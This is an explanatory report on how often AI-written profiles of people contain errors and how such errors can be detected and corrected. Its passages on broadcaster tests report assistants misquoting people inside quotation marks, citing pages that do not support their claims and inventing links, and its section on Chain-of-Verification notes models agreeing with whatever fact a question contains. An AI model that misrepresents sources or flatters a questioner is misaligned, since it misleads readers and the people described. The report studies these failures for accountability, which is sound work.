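Even with no instruction, Llama changed 16 of 53 correct answers and Qwen changed 19 of 51. Larger models were not reliably better at keeping their correct answers. When told to follow the document, the 70-billion-parameter Llama changed 91% of its correct medical answers. In a separate test of GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct answers. Software questions were the least affected, with flip rates of 17% to 35% across four open models.

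The most effective remedy was to state when the old information stopped applying. For 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, once with a date on which it was still valid and once with a later date. To pass, a model had to give the old answer for the earlier date and the current answer for the later one. Given only the dates, the largest Qwen and Llama models passed 6 and 7 of the 50 cases, respectively. When a sentence also stated when the old information expired, they passed 50 and 47. The small models improved much less.

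A staff page marked "2024" gives a date but doesn't show when Varnholt left the job. The model needs a page that includes the end date, such as one stating that she headed the agency from 2019 to March 2026.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking newer documents higher before the model saw them. With accurate dates, this lowered the flip rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but the rate stayed above 50% in all four comparisons. With inaccurate dates, the ranking never chose the current document. A website that puts today's date on every page could cause the same failure.

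Asking a model to judge the document was no substitute. The small Llama labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated documents, it still gave the former answer to 32 of 53 questions.

These rates don't apply directly to profiles. In the main test, each model saw a single document, while an assistant usually reads several pages and may notice that they disagree. Still, asking an assistant to "base the profile on her official website" is much like the instruction that roughly doubled the flip rate.

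### Errors by assistants in public use

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the largest test of assistants in the form most people use. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. The test covers news in general, but many of the errors concern people.

In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. They worked in 14 languages and asked the assistants to use each broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and three other qualities. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

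Some of the clearest errors were about who holds an office. In late May, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died on April 21 and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. ChatGPT also told the German broadcaster DW that Jens Stoltenberg was head of NATO and Olaf Scholz was German chancellor. According to DW, Friedrich Merz had replaced Scholz a month earlier. Gemini named a former Belgian justice minister as the current one.

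The BBC had found similar mistakes in an earlier test. According to Tech.co's news report *Study*, ChatGPT described Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister and Copilot described Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister, although both had left office.

Newspapers had covered all these departures heavily, so a lack of current pages can't explain the errors. Copilot evidently had the date of the pope's death but didn't use it. Gemini's answer had no links, so it may have come from memory. The EBU gives these cases as examples, so they don't show how often assistants name the wrong office holder.

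Journalists found fewer problems in answers about fixed facts. Excluding sourcing problems, they found significant issues in 14% of answers about where Elon Musk is from, compared with 40% of answers about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator. A profile is probably more reliable about someone's birthplace than about their politics.

Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant problems with the quotation. Perplexity changed a British union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by his economy minister, although the page it cited named the right speaker.

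The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that some broadcasters added. The EBU cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% to zero in the year to August 2025 as they adopted web search. NewsGuard saw this as one reason they repeated more false information. The same could happen with profiles if a few weak search results lead a model to write about someone it would otherwise have declined to describe.

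The EBU's percentages may be too high for today's assistants. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, both long superseded. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later. The journalists also worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers and want to change how the assistants use news.

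Newer tests are smaller or narrower. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking several Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok about claims that its reporters were about to debunk, then asked again after publishing each article. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, most of them about images and videos. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

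Only about four of the 39 were written claims about what a named person had said or done, or what office they held. In one of these, Grok attributed a remark that Britain had "lost its moral compass" to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected the quotation, but its answer now wrongly stated that Mamdani wasn't the mayor. Anyone who rechecked only the quotation would have missed the new error.

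OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through APIs, which they consider unrepresentative of ordinary use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. The objection is fair if the results are used to measure consumer apps, but it matters less for a profile database, because its developer would probably use an API too.

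For another project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks to track how the answers changed. The questions covered public affairs, such as voter identification rules, and many answers were reliable. But some presented outdated information as current, and a few models failed to give consistent answers. So even if a model answers correctly on the day of a test, the next user may get a wrong answer.

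Assistants did better in an August 2026 test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which put 30 questions based on false stories to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. These were prominent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran that fact-checkers had probably covered, but there is rarely a page correcting a wrong birth year for a local politician.

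### What a citation shows

The EBU's journalists also rated whether the sources an assistant gave supported its claims.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Sourcing problems affected 31% of answers. Gemini had by far the most, but all four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22% of answers. The quality of an assistant's citations was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

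Much of Gemini's result came from missing links. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made wrong or unverifiable claims about its sources, such as attributing a statement to a broadcaster while linking to another site. The EBU suspects that its own request to use a particular broadcaster may have encouraged such claims, but no other assistant made them in more than 4% of answers. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines in 2025 and judged all of them bad at citing news.

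These ratings apply to whole answers, so they don't measure how often a cited page supports a particular sentence. If each of Perplexity's answers contained ten sourced statements, its 15% could mean that anywhere from 1.5% to 15% of the statements had a serious problem, not counting minor problems.

Some citations have nothing to do with the claim. In the answer that named Francis as the current pope, ChatGPT correctly wrote that he became pope in March 2013 but cited the Wikipedia article on Yle, Finland's public broadcaster. Several assistants also produced plausible links to pages that didn't exist. A citation can also seem to cover the uncited claims around it. Perplexity named five of Vladimir Putin's children without a source in an answer that cited the Canadian broadcaster CBC elsewhere, and the broadcaster's journalist worried that readers would assume the names came from CBC's reporting.

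Even a page that contains the claim may be the wrong kind of source. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio programme as evidence. Asked how long Putin had been president, it cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. The journalist who rated the answer pointed out that these pages omit the constitutional changes that let him stay in office. Personal websites and company biographies can leave similar gaps in a profile, because the subject or an employer usually decides what goes in them. In Full Fact's test, a Gemini model cited fake news articles as evidence that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs.

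A cited page can also be accurate but about a namesake, as when a profile of Varnholt the hydrologist links to a database entry for the Olympic rower. Other pages are written by language models and may be no more reliable than the profile that cites them. If Saeed and Razniewski's generated encyclopedia credited Varnholt with the nonexistent Tolvane Medal, an assistant could cite it correctly and still be wrong. A second page that agrees might have copied the first. If someone published one of the biographies that wrongly called Monperrus a European Research Council laureate, later assistants could cite that page as evidence of the honour.

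## How far can the checking be automated?

Min and colleagues paid human fact-checkers $4 per biography in 2023. At that rate, checking a directory of 10,000 people once would cost $40,000, and some of its job titles would be out of date within weeks. Software is much cheaper. Some programs search only for signs that the model was guessing, such as answers that change between attempts, without looking anything up. Others search the web for each claim and have a language model compare the claim with the results. Either approach can shorten the list of claims a person has to check, but neither is yet accurate enough to certify a whole profile.

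### Comparing several profiles of one person

A model that has learned someone's birth year should give the same year every time, while a model that is guessing should give different ones. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this idea into a test that needs nothing but the model's own text:

1. The model writes a profile.
2. It answers the same request 20 more times, with a setting that makes its wording more random.
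3. For each sentence in the first profile, a second language model answers whether each of the 20 others supports it.
4. The sentence's score is the share of the 20 that don't support it, so 0 means full agreement and 1 means none.

SelfCheckGPT was tested on Wikipedia-style passages that GPT-3 had written about 238 subjects, nearly all of them people, from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. Human annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences and found inaccuracies in 73% of them. The method's average precision at finding those sentences was 93%, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that were wrong, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds.

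Much of that 93% is due to GPT-3's unreliability, since flagging sentences at random would have scored 73%. On a harder task, finding the seriously wrong sentences in passages that weren't entirely invented, the method scored 53%, compared with 30% for random flagging. Current models make far fewer errors than GPT-3 did, so finding their errors is probably closer to the harder task.

When Manakul and colleagues compared each passage with the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article instead of with 20 generated passages, the score on the harder task rose from 53% to 65%.

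### Grouping answers by meaning

SelfCheckGPT can flag a true claim just because the model chose to mention other things the next time. If one profile of Ilse Varnholt, the invented hydrologist, includes her memoir and the other 20 leave it out, the memoir looks made up. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoided this by asking about each claim directly:

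1. A language model splits the profile into claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The model that wrote the profile answers each question three times, without seeing the claim.
4. A program groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning.
5. It calculates how widely the answers to each question are spread over the groups, and averages the result over the six questions.

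The measure of spread is the semantic entropy. If P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

with the sum taken over all the groups. Without access to the model's probabilities, a simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each group. The result is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread out.

Two answers normally belong to the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. This rule can be too strict. A model that was asked when a British satellite broadcaster launched its digital service gave "1998" on some attempts and "1 October 1998" on others. The program put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a guess. For biographies, the researchers relaxed the rule and grouped two answers if at least one implied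 the other and neither contradicted the other.

In their biography test, GPT-4 wrote about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The researchers checked its 150 claims by hand and found 45 false. Semantic entropy separated the false claims from the true ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The sample is small, though, and the method requires 18 answers for every claim, or 540 for a profile with 30 claims. Most of the method's mistakes came from the second step, because the questions sometimes didn't address the point of the claim.

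### Questioning the draft

Chain-of-Verification goes further and has the model correct its own text. The model drafts a profile, writes questions to test its facts, and answers each question separately without seeing the draft. It then compares the answers with the draft and rewrites the profile to remove any inconsistencies. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) found this version of the method the most accurate for biographies.

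In one example, ChatGPT was asked for politicians born in New York and listed Hillary Clinton, but when asked only where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago. Llama 65B, an open model, did the same on a set of similar requests. Only about 17% of the names it listed were correct, yet it answered about 70% of the follow-up questions correctly.

On the FActScore biographies, the method raised Llama's factual precision from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate that supported claims per biography fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8, while unsupported claims fell from about 7.3 to 3.5. This is a much better tradeoff than with the filters that delete most of a text to meet an error target.

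Checking works better when the model can't see its draft. When it wrote and answered its questions in one pass with the draft in view, precision reached only 60.8%, because models tend to repeat errors they have already written. Open questions such as "Where was she born?" also worked better than yes-or-no questions, since Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact the question contained. Pasting a profile into a chatbot and asking "Is this correct?" is therefore the weaker method.

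These results come from an old model. A newer one that already writes short, cautious profiles may make fewer of the errors it can catch by questioning itself.

### Five birth years

Suppose that a model answers five separate requests for Varnholt's birth year with 1961, 1961, 1964, 1958 and 1961. Three answers fall into one group and the other two stand alone, so the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95

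Five identical answers would give an entropy of 0, and five different ones would give ln 5, or about 1.61. The biography version of the method also counts the year in the profile as a sixth answer, so its result depends on what the profile says. The last column of the table assumes that the five answers reflect how likely the model is to give each answer.

| Year in the profile | SelfCheckGPT score | Semantic entropy with the profile's year included | Chance that one fresh answer agrees |
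|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 60% |
| 1964 | 0.8 | 1.01 | 20% |
| 1970 | 1.0 | 1.24 | close to 0% |

All three methods rate 1961 as the safest year and 1970 as the most suspect. But if Varnholt was born in 1958, the model's most common answer is wrong, and Chain-of-Verification could replace a correct 1958 in the draft with 1961. The spread of answers shows that somebody should look up the year, but not which year is correct.

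### Errors that a model repeats

If the same model names Varnholt as head of the regional water agency five times out of five, the SelfCheckGPT score and the semantic entropy are both 0, and its answer to a fresh question confirms the claim. The checks miss that she left in March 2026. They would also miss the error if a model always gave her the birth year of the Olympic rower with the same name. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training data.

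Automated checking is severely limited in detecting outdated facts. Elbadry and colleagues tested consistency and confidence methods on former office holders, and the methods did about as well as chance.

Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty, including SelfCheckGPT, on short factual questions. On average, the detectors missed about a third of the models' confident errors. When the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", they expressed doubt instead of making most of the errors that no rewording could fix. They still stated a few of these errors with confidence, and the detectors missed half of those. Results varied widely between detectors, and both models tested were small.

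Checking one model's output with a different model helps only if the second model doesn't make the same error. Several models, for example, wrongly credited Monperrus with a European Research Council honour.

### Reading a model's internal activity

In the same experiments, methods that read a model's internal activity were best at detecting errors that persisted through every rewording. Most earlier work on such methods used questions with one short answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) extended these methods to long answers, where a single sentence can mix true and invented details.

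They trained probes, the same kind of simple classifier that Elbadry and colleagues used to predict which facts had changed. First they had several open models write long answers, including biographies of famous people. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each name, date and citation in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. From these labels, the probe learned to give every word fragment a score between 0 and 1,

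p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at that fragment, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A name or date takes the highest score of any fragment in it, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

For a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, and a version with adapters trained inside the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers, reached 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct details, the version with adapters caught 72% of the invented ones. It also works while the model is writing and adds almost no computation.

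Probes may still be usable without access to a commercial model's internal activity. An open model can process the finished text, and a probe on the open model can score it. Among the five models that Obeso and colleagues tested, this usually performed only slightly worse than a probe on the model that wrote the text. However, the probes did worse on text from larger models, probably because a small model has not learned the facts needed to detect some of their errors. This makes the approach less promising for profiles from the leading commercial models.

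The probes are also meant to detect wrong names, dates and citations, not wrong relationships between real ones. In "Varnholt wrote *Silt and Statute*", for example, the person and the book are both real, but Varnholt didn't write the book. When the researchers used a probe to make a model stop and decline doubtful questions, a meaningful drop in errors came with the loss of about half of the correct answers. They consider the method too unreliable for practical use.

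Later results differ on how much the internal activity adds. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better detection with a more complex probe. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that probes on a small Mistral model reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.64, while a method that used no internal activity reached 0.77 to 0.83. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, made a more useful comparison by testing how much a probe improves a strong detector that already has all the other information. On open-ended answers, adding the internal activity raised the AUROC by about 0.004.

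So people without access to a model's internals may not be missing much on average. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that access helps more with errors that a model repeats with confidence, but these are too rare to change an average score much.

### SAFE, a checker that searches

A program that looks things up can catch an error however often the model repeats it. The best-known one is the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 along with the LongFact requests. They ran it with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and Google Search. It works in five steps:

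1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself, for example by replacing "she" with "Ilse Varnholt".
3. Drop the claims that have nothing to do with the request.
4. Write a search query for each remaining claim and read the results, five times by default.
5. Decide whether the results support the claim.

Zhao and colleagues tested SAFE independently on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access judged each claim, and the majority decided. The table compares SAFE with the automatic version of FActScore and with BAFE, the checker Zhao and colleagues built for their work on profile length.

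| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per profile | Minutes per profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore did worst because it checks claims against a single Wikipedia page. It rejected a true claim in a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because Flaherty's page doesn't name the director. BAFE can avoid such mistakes because it falls back on a single Google search.

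Surprisingly, one search beat five. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same results, and that extra snippets without context could mislead the model. They also objected to the third step, the relevance filter, because it can remove claims that belong in the answer. BAFE is their own program, so its lead over SAFE needs independent confirmation. At SAFE's price, checking 10,000 profiles would cost about $4,900, an eighth of the cost of human checking, and running many checks at once would cut the waiting time.

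Agreement of 84% or 89% is low for checking a profile that is mostly right. In a profile with 30 claims, BAFE would disagree with the human majority on about three and SAFE on nearly five. If GPT-5 wrote the profile from memory, at its error rate of 3.7%, only about one claim would be false.

Errors can also enter before any search takes place, when claims are extracted from an answer. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four people examine 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to everyday questions. Nearly 13% were incomplete, and in half of those SAFE had dropped a condition. For example, one answer described what would happen to the gold price if demand for jewelry disappeared, but SAFE's version said only that the price could fall by 20% to 50%, without that condition. SAFE also missed claims that link two facts by time or cause, about one per answer.

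Biographies have a simpler structure and cause fewer of these problems, but the links between their claims can matter a lot. Varnholt left parliament during an inquiry into her expenses, which later cleared her. "She left parliament after the inquiry cleared her" is therefore false, but if a program splits it into "she left parliament" and "the inquiry cleared her", both parts are true. Liu and colleagues reduced the number of such gaps by having three language models look for them and repair the list of claims before the search.

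### Misses and false alarms

SAFE, BAFE and most newer checkers end with a verdict from an LLM judge. Before training their probes, Obeso and colleagues tested the judge that produced the labels. They paraphrased Wikipedia passages, planted 904 errors in them, and had Claude Sonnet 4 check the result with web search. It caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the details they hadn't changed. In a separate check of 50 labels, it agreed with a person on 84%. Newer judges are probably better, but planted errors may be easier to find than the errors a model makes itself.

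Some apparent false alarms turn out to be real errors. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a test in which judges sometimes flagged answers that had avoided a planted falsehood. People reviewed 25 of these cases and found that the judge had caught a different error in 22. Two others involved a mistake in the answer key, and one was unclear. *DeepFact* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a checking program that runs searches and had disagreed with a dataset's human labels. Experts rechecked 30 of the disputed claims without knowing which verdict came from the program, and agreed with the program on 28. The experts could use language models as well as search engines, which may have favored the program.

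This fits what OpenAI's staff found when they reviewed disagreements between people and the company's grader. But reviewing disagreements can't uncover errors that both the grader and the person missed.

Monperrus had LLM judges match biographies against his list of known errors, and found that strong judges don't always do well even on this easy task. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) found that scores from LLM judges tracked the number of planted errors less closely than scores from other automatic methods, even though the judges had a correct answer to compare with.

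### When the judge has the wrong evidence

A model that judges its own answers from memory overrates them. According to *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 rated 81% of its answers to one set of questions as correct. With web search, it rated 64% as correct, close to the 63% that were correct according to an answer key. Searching removed the bias because it gave the model information it had lacked when it wrote the answers.

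That result covers one old model judging itself. Two different models from the same company probably share much of their training data, so they may also share errors. It is less clear how much this affects a judge with web access. OpenAI's o3, which could search the web, showed little sign of leniency towards its own biographies.

Search gives the writer and the judge another way to share an error. If both find the old staff page that names Varnholt as head of the water agency, they will agree, even if they come from different companies. A judge that reads the same results as the writer mainly checks whether the writer copied them correctly.

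Missing evidence causes a different problem. *JuryProbe* (2026) gave judges a reference text along with each claim, and they handled wrong numbers and names well. Another test used 300 claims with added false statements that the reference neither supported nor contradicted. The judges accepted 42 of these claims (14%), while correctly accepting all 300 unaltered ones. An earlier version of the paper reported no such failures because a simulation had filled in the correct verdicts instead of running the judges.

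The Tolvane Medal is this kind of addition to a profile. The medal doesn't exist, so no page contradicts the claim that Varnholt won it. A judge that looks only for contradictions will accept the claim. One that requires support will reject it, but will also reject her real memoir if it finds no page that mentions the book.

### Dividing the work

We can roughly estimate how much work these tools could save from the measured rates. Suppose a model's profiles contain 1,000 claims, 37 of them false, matching GPT-5's error rate on biographies without browsing. The table applies the detection rates of Obeso and colleagues' probe and searching judge to these claims.

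| Per 1,000 claims | Probe | Searching judge |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 27 | 30 |
| True claims flagged | 96 | 152 |
| False claims missed | 10 | 7 |
| Flags that point to a real error | 22% | 16% |
| Unflagged claims that are false | 1.1% | 0.9% |

The rates come from different texts, so the columns don't show which tool is better. The rates also apply to names, dates and similar details, and may be worse for other claims. Still, the estimate suggests using the probe's flags to choose which claims a person checks. That person would look at 123 claims instead of 1,000 and find 27 of the 37 errors. Deleting every flagged claim automatically would remove three or four true claims for each false one.

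After that, many profiles would still contain an error. If 1.1% of the unflagged claims are false and errors are independent, more than a quarter of profiles with 30 such claims have at least one false claim. That error rate may be acceptable for a reading list of possible speakers, but not for an answer key.

Software can do the work that comes before a verdict. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with every split GPT-4 made when dividing their 21 biographies into claims, so a program can list the claims in an ordinary profile, provided someone checks whether the splitting has lost links of time or cause between them. It can find candidate pages for each claim and put the most doubtful claims first. It can also compare a date, figure or name with a page that a person has chosen, the task the judges in *JuryProbe* did well.

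A person still has to choose that page, making sure that it is about the same Ilse Varnholt as the profile and that it is recent enough. A person also has to decide what it means when a search finds nothing. For the Tolvane Medal, that may require writing to the body that supposedly awards it. A person has to look for omissions too, because every method here starts from the claims in the profile.

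## How should a profile be checked before it is used as reference data?

Someone who reads a profile on the way to a meeting may need to check only the job title. A directory or a study needs a more thorough check, because other people will rely on the stored facts without seeing the profile they came from. The work goes best in this order:

1. Fix the person's identity. Record a Wikidata number, birth year, occupation and one distinctive post, all from a source other than the profile. Without them, an accurate page about a namesake can confirm a false claim.
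2. Set an "as of" date. Nobody can mark "she heads the agency" true or false without knowing the day on which it has to be true.
3. Split the profile into claims, and keep any links of time or cause between them. A sentence can be half right.
4. Rank the claims by how fast they change and how much harm an error would do. If time runs out, the unchecked claims should be the least important ones.
5. Choose a type of source for each claim before searching. Otherwise it is tempting to accept the first page that agrees with the profile.
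6. Mark each claim supported, contradicted, outdated or not found. Each verdict needs a different repair.
7. Correct the claim, add dates to it or delete it. A claim that stays in with a question mark will probably lose the question mark when someone copies the data.
8. Look for important omissions, which a check of the existing claims can't reveal.
9. Store the source, the date of the check and an expiry date with each entry, so that the next person knows what to check again.

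### A worked example

Ilse Varnholt, her namesake and every source in this example are invented. Suppose that a model writes this profile on December 1, 2026:

> Ilse Varnholt, born in 1961, is a hydrologist. She rowed at the 1992 Olympics and sat in the regional parliament from 2011 to 2019, where her dam bill passed by 58 votes to 45. She won the Tolvane Medal in 2014. She left parliament during an inquiry into her expenses and now heads the regional water agency. She published a memoir in 2021 and is married to an architect.

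The checker first establishes her identity. Wikidata gives each person a separate number, and a search for her name finds two numbers, one for the hydrologist and one for the rower. Wikidata can be wrong, so the checker also opens the parliament's register of members, which lists the hydrologist's birth year as 1961. The Olympic results list the rower's as 1968. The checker then counts a page as evidence only if a detail on it, such as the birth year or the seat in parliament, links it to the hydrologist.

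The "as of" date is December 1, 2026, and the profile splits into ten claims. The claim about the inquiry is the first to check, because an error could amount to a false accusation. The current job comes next, because it is the most likely to have changed. The vote on the dam bill can wait, since the result won't change and a wrong figure would do little harm.

The best source depends on the type of claim.

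| Type of claim | Where to look first | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Elected office | Official register of members | It may not explain why someone left. |
| Job | Employer's dated announcement | Undated staff pages stay online after people leave. |
| Book or article | Library catalogue, publisher or journal | Catalogues can merge authors who share a name. |
| Prize | Awarding body's list of winners | The list may be incomplete, or the body may not exist. |
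| Vote or quotation | Official record or transcript | News reports may round or paraphrase. |
| Legal proceedings | The decision itself, and established news for what followed | An appeal may have changed the outcome. |
| Marriage and family | The person's own published statement, or established news | There may be no public source, and no need for the claim. |

When Saeed and Razniewski audited 20,092 claims from their generated encyclopedia, they searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that an article's wording couldn't influence the results. A search for "Ilse Varnholt Tolvane Medal" favors pages that repeat the claim, whereas a search for her name alone can find official biographies that show which honors she lists. But a search by name can miss obscure facts, so it makes sense to search for the person first and then for the individual claims that remain open.

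| Claim in the draft | Evidence | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1961 | Register of members | Supported | Keep |
| Is a hydrologist | Water agency's 2019 announcement | Supported | Keep |
| Rowed at the 1992 Olympics | Results list one Ilse Varnholt, born in 1968 | Contradicted | Delete |
| Sat in parliament from 2011 to 2019 | Register of members | Supported | Keep |
| Dam bill passed by 58 to 45 | Parliament's voting record | Supported | Keep |
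| Won the Tolvane Medal in 2014 | No winners' list, awarding body or news report | Not found | Delete |
| Left parliament during an expenses inquiry | Inquiry report | Supported | Add the outcome |
| Heads the water agency | Agency's notice of March 2026 | Outdated | Correct and add dates |
| Published a memoir in 2021 | National library catalogue | Supported | Keep |
| Is married to an architect | Nothing in the news or on her website | Not found | Leave out |

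The checker can give a firmer verdict on the Olympic claim than on the medal claim because the official results are a complete list. If the only Ilse Varnholt on it was born in 1968, the hydrologist didn't compete under that name. No such list exists for the medal, so the checker can't prove that she never won it and can only report where they looked. The claim about her marriage gets the same verdict as the medal claim, although in this example it is true. By leaving it out, the directory loses a private fact that it probably doesn't need.

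Six of the ten claims have support, so the draft's factual precision is 60%. The checker can disprove two claims, so the measured claim error rate is 20%. The real rate is 30%, because the medal is also invented but the checker can't disprove it.

To look for omissions, the checker reads a fuller account of Varnholt's career and searches for news from the past year. The inquiry cleared her, according to its report, but the draft leaves this out. A recent article reports that she became chair of the national flood commission in June 2026, and the commission's website confirms it.

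The new post needs an expiry date. If a post changes hands r times a year on average, and the directory will accept a chance c that the entry has gone out of date, the entry can stand for

t = −ln(1 − c) / r

years. This is the turnover formula that Elbadry and colleagues tested, solved for time. If the commission has changed its chair twice in ten years, r is 0.2, and accepting a 10% chance of a change gives about six months. A 5% chance gives three. A known end of term should override the formula.

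| Finished entry | Source | Checked | Check again by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse Varnholt, hydrologist, born in 1961 (not the rower born in 1968) | Register of members; agency's 2019 announcement; Wikidata number | Dec 1, 2026 | No fixed date |
| Member of the regional parliament, 2011–2019 | Register of members | Dec 1, 2026 | No fixed date |
| Her dam bill passed by 58 votes to 45 | Parliament's voting record | Dec 1, 2026 | No fixed date |
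| Left parliament during an inquiry into her expenses, which later cleared her | Inquiry report | Dec 1, 2026 | No fixed date |
| Headed the regional water agency from 2019 to March 2026 | Agency's notices of 2019 and 2026 | Dec 1, 2026 | No fixed date |
| Chair of the national flood commission since June 2026 | Commission's website | Dec 1, 2026 | June 1, 2027 |
| Published a memoir in 2021 | National library catalogue | Dec 1, 2026 | No fixed date |

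Each citation should link to the exact page, with a saved copy in case the page changes. The directory should also keep a private note of the two claims the checker couldn't find a source for, the model that wrote the draft, and the date it was written. Without that note, someone may see the medal in another generated profile next year and add it back.

### How many claims to check in a large collection

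A directory of 10,000 people with ten claims each holds 100,000 claims, which may be too many to check by hand. A random sample shows how reliable the collection is, though not which of the unchecked entries are wrong. If the expected claim error rate is p and the estimate should be within d of the true rate 95% of the time, the sample needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

claims. For an error rate near 4% and a margin of two percentage points, that is 369, or about 370. Halving the margin to one point takes four times as many.

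The formula assumes that the checker draws each claim separately from the whole collection. Those 370 claims would concern almost as many people, and the checker would have to settle the identity of each one. It is quicker to check whole profiles, but ten claims about one person provide less information than ten claims about ten people, because errors tend to cluster. If each profile has m claims, and the correlation between errors in the same profile is k, the sample has to grow by a factor of

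1 + (m − 1)k

With ten claims per profile and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the checker needs about 1,040 claims, or 104 complete profiles instead of 37.

Sometimes the sample contains no errors. If 1% of the claims in a collection were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of containing no errors. Finding none in 300 claims therefore suggests that the error rate is probably below 1%, assuming the checker notices every error. If the checker notices only 80% of errors, the same result suggests only that the rate is probably below 1.25%, so a second person should recheck some of the claims without seeing the first verdicts.

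An overall rate can also hide a field with many errors. Among 370 claims spread evenly over ten fields, only 37 concern current jobs, and a quarter of those could be wrong while the overall rate still looked acceptable. If the directory's users mostly want current jobs, the checker should sample those claims separately. The checker should also sample little-known people separately, for the same reason.

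### Correcting machine labels with human ones

An LLM judge can label all 100,000 claims, but its mistakes carry over into the estimated error rate. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small set of trusted labels to statistically correct for errors in a large set of machine labels. In the paper that introduced it, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), treating the machine labels as correct produced confidence intervals that missed the true value in every application tested.

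Suppose people check a random sample and find that a share h of its claims is false. The judge marks a share j of the same sample false, and a share J of the rest of the collection. The corrected estimate is

estimate = h + λ(J − j)

where λ sets how much weight the judge gets. Say people find 4% of the sample false, while the judge marks 9% of the sample and 8% of the rest. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4% + (8% − 9%) = 3%. The judge flags far too many claims, but it does so in both groups, so the excess cancels out. What remains is a hint that the sample happened to contain slightly more doubtful claims than the rest. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains.

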